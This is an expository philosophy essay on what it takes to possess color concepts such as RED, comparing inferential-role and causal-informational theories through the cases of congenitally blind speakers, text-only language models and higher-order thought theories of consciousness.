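# Inferential-Role and Causal-Informational Theories of Color Concepts: Blind Speakers, Language Models and Higher-Order Thought

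## Color words, color concepts and thoughts about experience

A color concept is the part of a thought that makes the thought about a color. Philosophers of mind and language disagree about what a thinker needs in order to have one, and the disagreement is easiest to see with speakers who differ in their access to color. Suppose that an adult with ordinary sight, an adult blind from birth and a text-only language model all produce the sentence "ripe tomatoes are red". The blind adult learned the word "red" in childhood from the people around her. The language model is a computer program that learned to produce sentences from a large body of writing, with no images or other sensor data.

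Producing the sentence is weak evidence of thinking that tomatoes are red, since a tourist can learn to pronounce a Hungarian sentence about tomatoes without knowing what it means. Having the thought requires something more, and the three speakers differ in what else they have. The sighted adult can pick the ripe tomatoes out of a crate by looking, has had visual experiences of red, and knows that a thing red all over is not green. Because she has all of these, her case doesn't show which of them matter. The blind adult knows a lot about what follows from something being red. She also handles tomatoes, asks sighted friends about their color and acts on the answers, but she has never seen red and cannot recognize it. The language model has only what text can provide.

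Studies of what blind speakers and language models know about color can help show whether they have the concept of red only if we have a view of what having that concept consists in. If it requires having seen red, neither an adult blind from birth nor a language model has it, though both may if command of the right inferences is enough. If it requires some connection to red things outside language, one might have the concept and the other lack it.

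### What a concept is

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. The thought that ripe tomatoes are red contains a concept of tomatoes and a concept of red. Capitals distinguish the concept, RED, from the word "red" and the color itself. Replacing RED with GREEN produces a different thought, and combining RED with BLOOD uses the same concept in a new one. Different languages can express the same concept. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*, the English "is red" and the German "ist rot" express a single concept, so two people with no common language can hold the same belief about tomatoes.

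Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The most common view in cognitive science is that it is a mental representation, something like a word in an internal language. Others think a concept is an ability, so that having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A third group identifies concepts with abstract meanings, or "senses", a notion that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The blind adult is an awkward case for the ability view, since she can draw inferences about red things but cannot tell them from others by looking. But the main questions about color concepts come up on all three views. Margolis and Laurence use the vocabulary of mental representations and leave readers who prefer another view to reframe the issues.

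One question about a concept is what it refers to. RED refers to red, the color of ripe tomatoes and fresh blood. A second question is what fixes the concept's content, making it a concept of red rather than of green or of nothing at all. A third is what a thinker must be able to do, or how she must be related to the world, to possess the concept and so have thoughts that contain it.

Two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in content. *Conceptual Role Semantics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "table salt" and "sodium chloride". Someone who knows both expressions can rationally accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke turned such cases into a test, on which two concepts are distinct if exchanging one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one.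 By this test, RED and THE COLOR OF RIPE TOMATOES are distinct concepts. It is trivial that ripe tomatoes have the color of ripe tomatoes, but someone could learn something from being told that they are red. If the blind adult can think of red only by description, perhaps as the color that sighted people call "red", then she refers to red without having the sighted adult's concept. Whether she is limited in that way is part of the dispute.

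Peacocke also distinguishes concepts by their possession conditions, so for him what it takes to have RED determines which concept RED is. One could instead hold that a sighted and a blind thinker can have the same concept by different means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as open questions whether there is only one way to possess a given concept and whether possession requires complete understanding. A blind adult might have RED by an unusual route, or she might have only a partial grasp of it.

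### The color and the experience of the color

The concept RED applies to things like tomatoes, paint and traffic lights. EXPERIENCE OF RED is a mental-quality concept, meaning a concept of the experience of a color rather than of the color itself, and it applies to states of a perceiver. A person looking at a white wall under a red lamp can correctly think that the wall is not red and that she is having an experience of red. Conversely, a tomato in a dark cellar is still red on the ordinary view, though nobody is experiencing it.

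Concepts of perceptible properties differ from concepts of experiences, though the two are easy to confuse. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) discuss examples from wine and music in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. A taster who acquires the concept OAKY can think about a property of the wine, and a listener who acquires OBOE can think about a type of sound. Neither concept is about the experience of tasting or hearing, even if acquiring it changes what that experience is like.

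An account of how someone acquires RED may therefore leave EXPERIENCE OF RED unexplained. A small child who sorts red blocks from blue ones and uses both words correctly plausibly has RED, but it is doubtful that she has a concept of experience yet, and without one she cannot think of anything as an experience of red. A blind adult could reliably judge which things are red with help from sighted friends or a handheld device that announces colors, but neither would give her an experience of red to think about. She does know that other people have color experiences, that these come through the eyes, and that they can mislead in odd lighting. That may be enough for some concept of the experience of red, though perhaps not for the concept that a sighted person applies to her own case. A language model's training text covers both red things and what it is like to see them, but the model has never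 encountered red things and, as far as its training goes, has had no visual states.

### Locke's claim about the blind

The historical starting point is a story that the English philosopher John Locke told in the late seventeenth century, in *An essay concerning human understanding*. A studious blind man had puzzled over the names of colors with the help of books and friends, and one day he boasted that he finally understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what scarlet was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

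Locke's argument rests on his theory that a word stands for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. A definition conveys this idea through several other words, each of which stands for an idea of its own. This works if the idea is complex and the hearer already has the ideas that make it up. It cannot work for a simple idea, because a simple idea has no parts for the other words to convey. Locke thinks the idea of red is simple, and he concludes that it can reach the mind only through the eyes and that a person who has never seen red cannot learn from words what "red" signifies.

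Locke holds that a description can convey a complex idea only to someone who already has the simple ideas that make it up. Someone who knows the colors but has never seen a rainbow could understand the word "rainbow" perfectly from an account of its shape, its size and the order of its colors. A blind man could never understand the word from the same account, however exact. But Locke allows that a blind man can learn some words for visible things, such as "statue", because touch has given him ideas of shape.

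Locke also separated a sensation from its cause. Some of his contemporaries explained light as a stream of tiny globules striking the back of the eye. Locke argues that even if they are right, a blind man could understand the explanation completely and still have no idea of light, only an idea of what produces it. He reserves the word "light", properly used, for the sensation produced in the perceiver. His argument therefore applies most directly to the experience. One could agree that no description conveys the sensation of red to a person who has never had it, but maintain that such a person can think about the color of tomatoes. Locke himself could not easily accept this position, because he holds that the word means the sensory idea.

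Few philosophers now accept that part of his view. Margolis and Laurence note that Locke and other early writers often took ideas to be mental images, whereas on modern theories of mental representation, much thinking does not depend on images. But if RED is not an image of red, something else must make it a concept of red.

### Two families of theory

On inferential-role theories, the meaning of a word is the pattern of inferences to and from sentences containing it, and to have a concept is to be prepared to make the corresponding inferences in thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, a person has the concept VIXEN if she is prepared to move from the thought that something is a female fox to the thought that it is a vixen, and from there to the thought that it is a mammal. For RED, the inferences would include those from "it is scarlet" to "it is red",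 and from "it is red" to "it is colored" and "it is not blue". Proponents disagree about whether the pattern also includes what Wilfrid Sellars called language-entry moves, which are steps from a perceptual situation to a claim, as when someone sees a tomato and says "that is red".

Causal-informational theories, whose best-known proponents are Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, explain content by the connection between thoughts and the things they are about. Roughly, a concept is RED because red things reliably cause it to occur in the thinker's mind, and would do so in a range of circumstances beyond the actual ones. The inferences the thinker then draws are not part of what makes it a concept of red, although they may help to maintain this lawful link. These theories are also called input semantics, because they locate content in what leads to a mental state rather than in what the rest of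 the mind does with it.

### Higher-order thought theory

On one theory of consciousness, having the concept EXPERIENCE OF RED matters for much more than the meaning of words. The theory starts from the premise that perception can be unconscious. A daydreaming driver stays on the road, so she must in some sense see it, but afterwards she realizes that she was not consciously aware of much of the route. In blindsight, damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in a region of the visual field, yet they are remarkably accurate when experimenters ask them to guess whether a grating in that region is horizontal or vertical. The theory tries to explain what ordinary conscious seeing has that these cases lack.

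Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the idea that people are always aware, in some way, of their own conscious states. He calls this the transitivity principle and treats it as common sense, prior to any theory. Higher-order thought theory explains this awareness as a thought. In its simplest form, the theory is that a mental state is conscious when a person has a suitable thought that she is in that state. On this account, a person consciously sees red when she has the right kind of visual state and a thought that she is experiencing red.

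The word "suitable" mainly excludes thoughts reached by conscious inference. Someone who infers from a session with her psychiatrist that she must want to kill her boss has a thought about her desire, but the desire may still not feel like a conscious one. The higher-order thought need not itself be conscious, and usually it is not. If it had to be, it would need a further thought about it, which would need another, and so on without end.

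The theory requires concepts because the higher-order state is a thought, and thoughts consist of concepts. No one can think that she is experiencing red without a concept that represents the experience. So a creature with no such concept could not consciously experience red as red, however well its eyes worked. (A rival theory, on which we perceive our own mental states by a kind of inner sense, avoids this consequence, since perceiving something does not obviously require a concept of it.) Critics object that infants and animals seem to have conscious experiences but may well lack concepts of mental states. Peter Carruthers once accepted that most animals have no conscious experiences. Most other higher-order theorists do not want to accept this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* reports the reply that the necessary thoughts may be less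 sophisticated than they seem.

David Rosenthal makes a stronger claim, that new concepts can change what an experience is like. He argues that people have new taste experiences after a wine course because they can now think about their experiences in finer terms. But OAKY, as noted above, is a concept of a property of wine, and a critic can say that learning it reorganizes perception without any thought about experience. The example would support Rosenthal only if the taster also gained a concept of the experience of oakiness, and that concept caused the change.

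Higher-order thought theorists disagree about whether the higher-order thought has to occur. Rosenthal holds that a state is conscious only if one actually has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that one is in that state. Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious if it is disposed to cause such a thought, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. He wanted to avoid positing an enormous number of thoughts. A person looking down on a city from a tower seems to be conscious of trees, roads, cars and countless colors at once, and it is hard to believe that she has a separate thought about each, or one vastly complicated thought about them all. Rosenthal objects that it is not obvious how merely being disposed to have a thought could make anyone aware of anything. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrows Daniel Dennett's example that people know zebras in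 the wild do not wear overcoats, even if they have never thought about it.

On both versions, the thinker needs a concept of the experience. Rosenthal holds that she applies one in a thought every time she consciously sees red, while Carruthers requires only that her mind be ready to apply one. He adds that this readiness gives the perception a second content, so that it represents both red and the experience of red. This claim depends on a particular view of how mental states get their content. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories, though he still thinks his old version is better than Rosenthal's. According to a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now argues for global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when working memory sustains it and so makes it available to other systems that draw on working memory.

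## The inferences that color words take part in

Carruthers's claim that a perception can gain a second content depends on the idea that how the rest of the mind uses a state partly determines what the state represents. Inferential-role theories apply a similar idea to words and concepts. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, grants that these theories look least suited to concepts of observable properties such as colors, because people typically apply these concepts by looking and not by reasoning from something else. If RED nevertheless gets its content from inferences, we should be able to say which ones.

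### What follows from "it is red"

A speaker who understands "red" is prepared to make steps such as these:

- from "the ball is scarlet" to "the ball is red", and from there to "the ball is colored";
- from "the ball is red all over" to "the ball is not green all over";
- from "the ball is red" and "the cube is pink" to "the ball is darker than the cube";
- from "the ball is orange" to "the ball's color lies between red and yellow";
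- from "the ball is red", "the light is good" and "she is facing the ball" to "she sees that the ball is red", provided that she can perceive colors.

*How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli, 2023) gives most of these examples and describes them in terms of what speakers commit themselves to when they make a claim. Someone who says that a ball is scarlet is committed to its being red, and someone who says that it is red gives up the right to say that it is green. The inference from "scarlet" to "red" holds in only one direction, since a crimson ball is red but not scarlet. Red and green, however, exclude each other. Together, these inferences place red among the colors, with certain shades under it, certain colors next to it and others that it rules out.

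None of these steps is good because of its logical form. Sellars called them material inferences because they depend on the particular concepts involved. Another example is concluding that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh because Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton. On Sellars's view, being ready to make such inferences is part of having the concepts. A logician might instead say that a speaker who infers "red" from "scarlet" silently adds the premise "whatever is scarlet is red", which makes the argument formally valid. Sellars rejected this account as a dogma. It implies that the speaker can already think that scarlet things are red, so she must have both concepts before she makes the inference.

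The speaker need not be able to state any of the rules. Brandom describes grasping a concept as know-how, a practical ability to tell what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from. He takes from the philosopher Michael Dummett the idea that the use of any expression has these two sides, the circumstances in which it is correct to apply it and the consequences of doing so. Grasping the concept requires knowing both. If you had an infallible tester that lit up in the presence of all and only "gleeb" things, you could sort them from the rest, but you would have no idea what you were saying about them by calling them gleeb. A recruit who has learned that AWOL soldiers are liable to arrest, but not what makes a soldier AWOL, has also missed half of the concept.

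A blind adult with a device that announces colors can infer much more from it than the owner of the gleeb tester can from the tester. When the device announces that a shirt is red, she can conclude that it is not green, that it will look darker than a pink one and that a sighted friend will see its color if the light is good. She lacks the usual way of establishing that something is red. Whether that leaves a gap in her understanding depends on whether the usual way is part of the meaning of "red".

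On any inferential-role theory, no one can have the concept RED without having other concepts. Brandom argues that applying a concept counts as making a judgment only if other judgments can follow from it, and those judgments require other concepts. Sellars went further, holding that, in an important sense, one has no concept of the observable properties of physical objects unless one has all such concepts. Simonelli doubts that this is quite right, but he agrees that having color and shape concepts requires having concepts of other kinds. For instance, the inference about seeing the ball involves concepts of light, position and perception.

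### Whether seeing is part of the role

Inferential-role theories differ over language-entry transitions, which Sellars set alongside transitions within language and out of it. When a driver sees a traffic light and thinks "the light is red", she makes a language-entry transition. She then infers "I must stop", a transition within language, and presses the brake, a language-departure transition. On the usual reading of Sellars, the entry from seeing is as basic to the meaning of "red" as the inference to "colored". Simonelli thinks this reading is too simple. Sellars did hold that all three kinds of transition help to determine what he called an expression's meaning. But he regarded only steps within language as moves in the proper sense, because a move leads from one position in a game to another, and having a sensation of red is not a position in the game. On Simonelli's reading, the content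 of the concept comes only from steps within language.

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, wants a theory of meaning that helps to explain what people think and do, so he separates two aspects of meaning. Narrow meaning depends only on what is in a person's head, while wide meaning also depends on which things outside the head she refers to. Block imagines a teenager on Earth and her exact duplicate on a distant planet, each of whom says "Michael Jackson struts". The wide meanings differ because the teenagers refer to different singers, but the narrow meaning is the same because the sentence has the same connections to their fantasies and ticket buying. Block's conceptual role semantics explains narrow meaning by the role an expression plays in a person's thinking.

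Philosophers call an inferential role long-armed if it includes things outside the thinker, and short-armed if it does not. A long-armed role for RED could begin with a tomato, which causes a visual state, which leads to the thought that the tomato is red. A short-armed role leaves out the tomato but can include the visual state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "short-armed" to theories that admit only transitions within language, whereas Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, calls his own theory short-armed but counts steps from perception to belief as inferences, because the perception and the belief are both in the mind. A perceptual response to red is irrelevant only if the role is limited to transitions within language.

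If the inferential role of RED includes only what happens inside the body, something else must connect the concept to red things. The encyclopedia attributes a two-factor account to Block, in which inferential role explains narrow content and another theory, perhaps a causal one, explains reference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman instead includes perception of external objects and action on them in the role itself. A theory of either kind can require a perceptual response for RED. For Block, the response would be a visual state of the kind that red things normally produce, and for Harman, it would be an interaction with the red things themselves.

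Brandom's theory also differs from Block's in that it concerns the transitions that a speaker ought to make, or may make, in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Block's concerns those that a thinker makes or would make in various circumstances. *Making It Explicit* (1994) distinguishes three grades of inferentialism. Weak inferentialists hold only that inferential connections are necessary for conceptual content. Strong inferentialists, among whom Brandom counts himself, hold that these connections are sufficient if we understand inference broadly, and hyper-inferentialists hold that they are sufficient even if we understand it narrowly. Most commentators take "broadly" to cover steps that do not start from a claim, such as that from the visible presence of a red traffic light to "this traffic light is red". On that reading, a perceptual response to red would also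 be part of the role.

Simonelli argues that strong inferentialism, understood in this way, is circular. It includes a rule like "anyone who is in the circumstance of seeing a red ball may claim that the ball is red". An inferentialist aims to explain what it is for something to be red through the rules for using "red", but we can't understand this rule unless we already know what it is for a ball to be red. Simonelli concludes that an inferentialist must drop the rule. The philosophers Michael Kremer and John McDowell keep it and accept that inferences are only part of the content of "red", but Simonelli argues that this gives up on inferentialism.

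He replaces the rule with inferences that one speaker makes about another. These are called cross-perspectival inferences because the person who draws the conclusion is not the person who sees. Suppose that Ben is keeping track of what Ann may claim about a ball. If Ben accepts that the ball is red, that the light is good and that the ball is in front of Ann, he must accept that Ann is "positioned to see" that it is red. But she may be color-blind, so Ben also needs the claim that she is a capable perceiver of colors. He may presume this if she is an adult human being, but must withdraw it if he learns that she is color-blind. From these two claims, he may conclude that Ann sees that the ball is red. Because seeing is a way of knowing, he must then accept that she knows it. Saying that she knows it means treating her as committed and entitled to the claim, and accepting the claim oneself.

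Ann judged that the ball is red by looking, not by inference. But Ben relies only on inferences from claims to other claims to conclude that she is entitled to say so, and Simonelli holds that such inferences are enough to account for the fact that people apply the word "red" by looking. He thinks Brandom meant this by "broad" inference and is therefore really a hyper-inferentialist.

A blind person can play Ben's part as well as anyone. She can conclude that Ann sees that the ball is red and that she herself does not, even though it is right in front of her. No rule requires the person drawing the inferences to respond to red by sight. So if mastering Simonelli's rules is sufficient for having RED, blindness does not prevent someone from having it.

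That "if" is important because Simonelli offers an account of what sentences in a public language mean, not a test for individual speakers. He separates this account from an explanation of why the language has the rules it has, which he says will mention things like balls, light waves and brain states. His theory is compatible with the view that no community could have arrived at our rules for "red" unless most of its members could see colors.

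The same separation weakens Simonelli's charge that theories like Block's are circular. Chalmers distinguishes the view that meanings are inferential roles from the view that expressions have their meanings because of their inferential roles. A theorist who holds the second view wants to explain what makes a thought about red, and she can mention red things without claiming to have explained what red is. Similarly, a biologist can say that a frog's eye responds to flies without first defining "fly" in terms of frogs. Simonelli's argument therefore works best against someone who shares his more ambitious aim, and it doesn't show that seeing is irrelevant to having the concept.

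### Exchanging red and green

If inferences between sentences alone fix what color words mean, they must determine that "red" refers to red and not to some other color. A small example shows how much they can leave open.

Red, yellow, green and blue can be arranged on a circle in that order, so that each color has two neighbors and one opposite. Red shades into yellow through orange and into blue through purple, but any path around the circle from red to green passes through yellow or blue. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four colors while keeping the inferences between the words the same. If the only inferences were that each of the four is a color and excludes the rest, all 24 assignments would fit equally well.

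If we add claims about which colors are neighbors, "red" can still refer to any of the four colors. "Yellow" must then refer to one of that color's two neighbors, "blue" to the other, and "green" to the opposite color. That leaves four times two, or eight, assignments.

| "red" refers to | "yellow" refers to | "green" refers to | "blue" refers to | Is "the purest yellow is the lightest" still true? |
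|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | green | blue | yes |
| yellow | green | blue | red | no |
| green | blue | red | yellow | no |
| blue | red | yellow | green | no |
| red | blue | green | yellow | no |
| green | yellow | red | blue | yes |
| yellow | red | blue | green | no |
| blue | green | yellow | red | no |

The last column adds the claim that the purest yellow is lighter than the purest red, green or blue. This is true only if "yellow" refers to yellow, which leaves the original assignment and one that exchanges red with green. Other color words can be reassigned to match the exchange, so that "scarlet" refers to a shade of green, "pink" to pale green, and "orange" to the shades between green and yellow. The inferences from "scarlet" to "red" and from "red" to "darker than pink" then remain valid.

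More claims about lightness might rule out the exchange. For instance, if the purest red and the purest green differ in lightness, a claim about which is lighter will be false when they trade places. But "lighter" is also a word, and so far we have only its inferences to determine what it means. If it can refer to being darker, then "the purest yellow is the lightest" will be true when "yellow" refers to the darkest of the four colors. If that color is blue, two of the assignments that the claim had ruled out are possible again.

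"Grass is green" connects a color word to something outside the color circle, and it rules out the exchange if "grass" refers to grass. The sentence is true on the original assignment, but if "green" refers to red, it means that grass is red, which is false. If inferences alone must also settle what "grass" refers to, however, "grass" could refer to ripe tomatoes and "ripe tomatoes" to grass. "Grass is green" would then mean that ripe tomatoes are red, and "ripe tomatoes are red" would mean that grass is green, so both sentences would still be true.

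Adding more facts about grass, such as that cows eat it and that it grows on lawns, doesn't fix what "green" refers to, because "cow", "eat" and "lawn" can be reinterpreted in the same way. We can pair off all the things in the world however we like, then let each name refer to the partner of the thing it used to refer to, and each predicate apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. If grass was among the green things, then its partner is among the partners of the green things, so "grass is green" stays true. The same reasoning applies to relations such as eating, and in the end to every sentence. Under most such pairings, "green" applies to a scattered collection of objects and not to the things of one color. Requiring color words to refer to real colors would add a restriction on reference beyond the inferences.

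Chalmers makes the general objection that it is hard to see how inferential role could determine content, because one can easily permute the contents of many representations without changing the inferential role of any of them. He counts this among the reasons that attempts to explain all mental content in a single way stalled in the 1990s.

In his own two-tier solution, a small group of basic concepts get their content by some means other than inference, and inferences from these give content to the rest. If GREEN is basic, for example, a thinker could use it with other basic concepts to fix a concept of grass. The permutation then cannot begin, because the basic concepts are already attached to the world.

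Chalmers lists color concepts among the likely basic ones and suggests that the content of RED may come from the experience of redness, though he is unsure what to say about basic concepts. If he is right about color, the inferences listed at the start of this section do not give RED its content, even if they help explain less basic concepts. His treatment is still inferentialist in one sense, because he counts the step from an experience of red to the judgment that something is red as a kind of inference and thinks it may be part of the concept.

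A blind adult could not take that step, but Chalmers's treatment of "arthritis" suggests that she might defer to other speakers instead. Someone who knows little about arthritis can do this, and is then disposed to infer from "he has arthritis" to something like "he has the disease that people here call 'arthritis'". A blind speaker could similarly use "red" for whatever color people around her call "red". Chalmers would say that a speaker who relies on deference possesses the concept without having mastered it.

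Theorists who include language-entry moves in a word's role have another answer. If seeing tomatoes, and not seeing grass, entitles people to say "that is red", then exchanging red with green changes the role. This answer works only if the role includes the tomatoes themselves. If the role begins with a visual state, these theorists must still explain what makes that state a response to red.

Hyper-inferentialists cannot give this answer, but they can question whether the objection is fair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deflationary view, on which truth is not a substantial relation between sentences and the world. On this view, to understand "true" is just to accept statements like "the proposition that grass is green is true if and only if grass is green". If the same is true of reference, a theory of meaning need not explain how any further relation attaches "red"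 to red. It only needs to give "red" and "green" different roles. The four words on the circle do not meet even this requirement, because "red" and "green" have exactly matching roles there. "Grass is green" helps such a hyper-inferentialist because it connects "grass" with "green" but not with "red". The two roles would then differ even if the referents of all the words could be permuted together.

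This works only if the connection between "green" and "grass" is part of the meaning of "green", which is hard to believe. A person who has always lived in a desert may think that grass is yellow, and she seems to be wrong about grass, not about what "green" means.

### Which inferences belong to the meaning

The desert-dweller's mistake raises an old problem for inferential-role theories. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore set out an argument for holism, the view that all of an expression's inferential relations make up its meaning. The argument assumes that at least some of them do, and that no principled line separates those that do from those that don't. If holism is true, two people who disagree about anything involving red, such as whether some variety of apple is red when ripe, mean different things by "red" and so cannot really be disagreeing. One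 person would also mean different things by "red" before and after she changed her mind about the apple. And since no two people share all their beliefs, no two people would ever mean the same thing by what they say.

Holism denies the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. An analytic truth is true because of what its words mean, as "vixens are female" appears to be, while a synthetic truth also depends on how the world is. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in the mid-twentieth century that the distinction has no principled basis, and many philosophers agree.

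Fodor and Lepore do not endorse holism. They argue that inferential-role theories conflict with compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. They say we need this principle to explain how people can understand endless sentences they have never heard. Their example is "brown cow". If you believe brown cows are dangerous, you will infer "it is dangerous" from "it is a brown cow", so this inference is part of the role that "brown cow" has for you. But it does not come from "brown" or from "cow", since you needn't think that brown things in general are dangerous, or that cows are. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of its parts, but its inferential role does not come from the roles of its parts, so the two are different.

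Replacing inferences with degrees of confidence makes no difference. Suppose there are 10,000 brown things and 1,000 cows, ten of the cows are brown, and the only dangerous things are nine of those ten. Then 0.09 percent of brown things, 0.9 percent of cows and 90 percent of brown cows are dangerous, and no one could work out the third figure from the first two.

An inferentialist can reply that only analytic inferences contribute to meaning. "Brown" implies "not green", so "brown cow" implies "not a green cow", and this inference does come from the parts. Fodor and Lepore agree that the reply would restore compositionality. But an analytic inference is one that meaning guarantees, so it seems circular to explain meaning by analytic inferences. Compositionality is not enough to separate analytic inferences from others. It supports the step from "brown cow" to "brown", which depends on the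 structure of the phrase, but it does not settle whether a step that depends on a single word, such as "cow" to "animal", is part of the word's meaning. Nearly all of the color inferences depend on single words, including those from "scarlet" to "red" and from "red" to "not green".

So one cannot accept both inferential-role semantics and compositionality while rejecting the analytic/synthetic distinction. This also undermines the argument for holism. If there is a principled distinction, that argument's second assumption is false. Otherwise, Fodor and Lepore think we must reject its first assumption, because we cannot give up compositionality.

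Some holists, including Block and Harman, reply that communication requires only similar meanings, not identical ones. On this view, a blind and a sighted speaker would understand each other about red because their inferences largely overlap. But measuring the overlap requires counting the inferences they share. Suppose that both infer from "it is red" to "it is not green". This is the same inference only if they mean the same by "green", and the holist has said that they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection in general terms. Fodor and Lepore add that if meanings are only roughly alike, compositionality becomes rough too, and it is unclear what it would be to "sort of" understand a new sentence. They concede that no one has shown the similarity view to be impossible.

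Brandom's emphasis on norms partly solves this problem. If the role of "red" consists of the inferences that speakers ought to make, then the desert-dweller and her neighbors can disagree about grass and still be subject to the same norms. Brandom also allows that people grasp concepts to different degrees. A metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does because she has mastered more of the inferences. A blind speaker might likewise have a good but incomplete grasp of a meaning that belongs to the whole community. This separates what a word means from how well an individual understands it, but leaves open which norms fix the meaning. "You ought to infer that it is colored" looks like one of them. "You ought to infer that it reflects light of long wavelengths" is usually good advice, but it probably doesn't fix the meaning, because people had the concept RED long before anyone knew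 about wavelengths.

Localists, whom Chalmers calls molecularists, hold that only some of a concept's inferences matter, and they accept that they must say which. Chalmers, himself a localist, counts the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" but not the one from "bachelor" to "untidy". He would count the a priori inferences, those that a person can justify without evidence from experience. To avoid circularity, he looks for a psychological mark that identifies these inferences without mentioning what they are about. They may be the ones that a thinker finds compelling without basing them on anything else (an idea he takes from Peacocke), the ones she would never give up, or the ones that have a distinctive feel. Chalmers thinks each of these marks is imperfect, and he regards the problem of picking out the right inferences without circularity as the most serious objection to his view.

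The encyclopedia reports a more general defense by the philosopher Paul Boghossian. If we replace "bachelors" with its synonym "unmarried men", "all bachelors are unmarried men" becomes "all unmarried men are unmarried men", a truth of logic. So anyone who denies that there are any facts about which sentences are analytic must also deny that there are facts about which words are synonymous and, it seems, that there are facts about meaning. Few philosophers of any school want to do that. The argument protects color words less than it protects "bachelor", because "red" has no synonym that contains "not green", so substituting synonyms does not turn "nothing is both red and green all over" into a truth of logic. Even if Boghossian is right that some sentences are analytic, a localist about color needs a separate reason to count this one as analytic.

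A localist may be able to use Chalmers's marks to pick out the inferences that make up a color word's role. The inferences from "red" to "not green" and from "scarlet" to "red" strike most people as compelling and are hard to imagine giving up. "The purest yellow is the lightest" is less clear, since a person might understand all four color words without having compared them for lightness. "Grass is green" fails the tests, because it rests on evidence and a bad enough drought could make it false. The result is a role for "red" that people with very different beliefs can share, including blind people. But leaving out "Grass is green" also removes what distinguished "red" from "green" in the example, so the localist needs something other than inferences between sentences to distinguish them.

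## The lawful link between color concepts and colors

People use "red" for red things and "green" for green things. Causal-informational theories build on this difference, so color concepts ought to suit them, and a causal theory that fails for RED will probably fail for all other concepts too. Chalmers considers causal theories promising for perception and for concepts of observable properties, but hopeless for concepts such as DEMOCRACY.

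The crudest causal theory, on which RED is about whatever causes it, fails. A white wall under a red lamp, a blow to the head and the question "What color are fire engines?" can each make someone think "red", but RED is not a concept of lamps, blows or questions. A causal theory therefore has to separate the causes that give a concept its content from its other causes.

### Information about color

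Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, begins with signals that need have nothing to do with minds. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, and the needle of a fuel gauge carries information about the tank, because each depends in a lawful way on the thing it carries information about. His definition uses probability. A signal r carries the information that an object s is F if and only if

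P(s is F, given r and k) = 1 and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose you look at a shirt in a shop. Your visual state carries the information that the shirt is red only if, given that state and your background knowledge, there is no chance that it is another color. If you already knew that the shop sells only red shirts, looking gives you no information that this one is red, because the probability was 1 before you looked. Background knowledge can also add to what a signal carries. To someone who knows that the shirt is either red or green, the words "it isn't green" carry the information that it is red.

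Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a shirt is red and the information that it is cotton, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that it is both, since the probability of both could be below 0.9. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals, which would violate what he calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Two links of 0.91 can make a chain of only 0.83, which is below the threshold. Third, he thinks a lower threshold would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the ball is red, and he sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

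Dretske answers the objection that no signal makes anything certain by arguing that we always measure how one thing varies with another against a background that we hold fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. A voltmeter's spring could in principle start to behave like putty, but nobody counts this possibility as noise in a working instrument. He likewise treats the probability that a normal adult is hallucinating an entire football game as zero. He admits that what we hold fixed is partly a pragmatic matter, and says the same of our ordinary judgments about who knows what.

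The dependence must also support counterfactuals. A thermometer in your living room carries information about the temperature of that room, but not of a neighbor's equally warm room, because it would not show this temperature unless your room had it. Similarly, if all the red blocks in a nursery happen to be wooden, a child's visual state can carry the information that a block is red but not that it is wooden.

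### Mistakes about color

On this definition there is no false information, but people often think that something is red when it isn't. Dretske therefore distinguishes a concept's content from the information that each of its occurrences carries. He compares concepts to the symbols on a map. Blue ink means water because map-makers gave it the job of carrying the information that there is water in a certain place, and it still means water where they have made a mistake.

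A concept acquires its function through learning. Suppose a teacher shows a child red blocks and blocks of other colors and corrects her mistakes. In time, a structure in the child's head comes to respond consistently to the information that a block is red, and this structure is her concept RED. If she later applies it to a white wall under a red lamp, her belief is false because the structure developed to carry the information that something is red, and the wall is white.

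Every red block in the lesson is also colored, so the samples alone do not show whether the child has learned RED or COLORED. Dretske discusses a similar case, in which a child learns WATER from samples that all contain oxygen. Testing her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, will show whether she has become sensitive to water or to oxygen. By the same test, a child who does not call blue blocks "red" has learned more than the concept COLORED.

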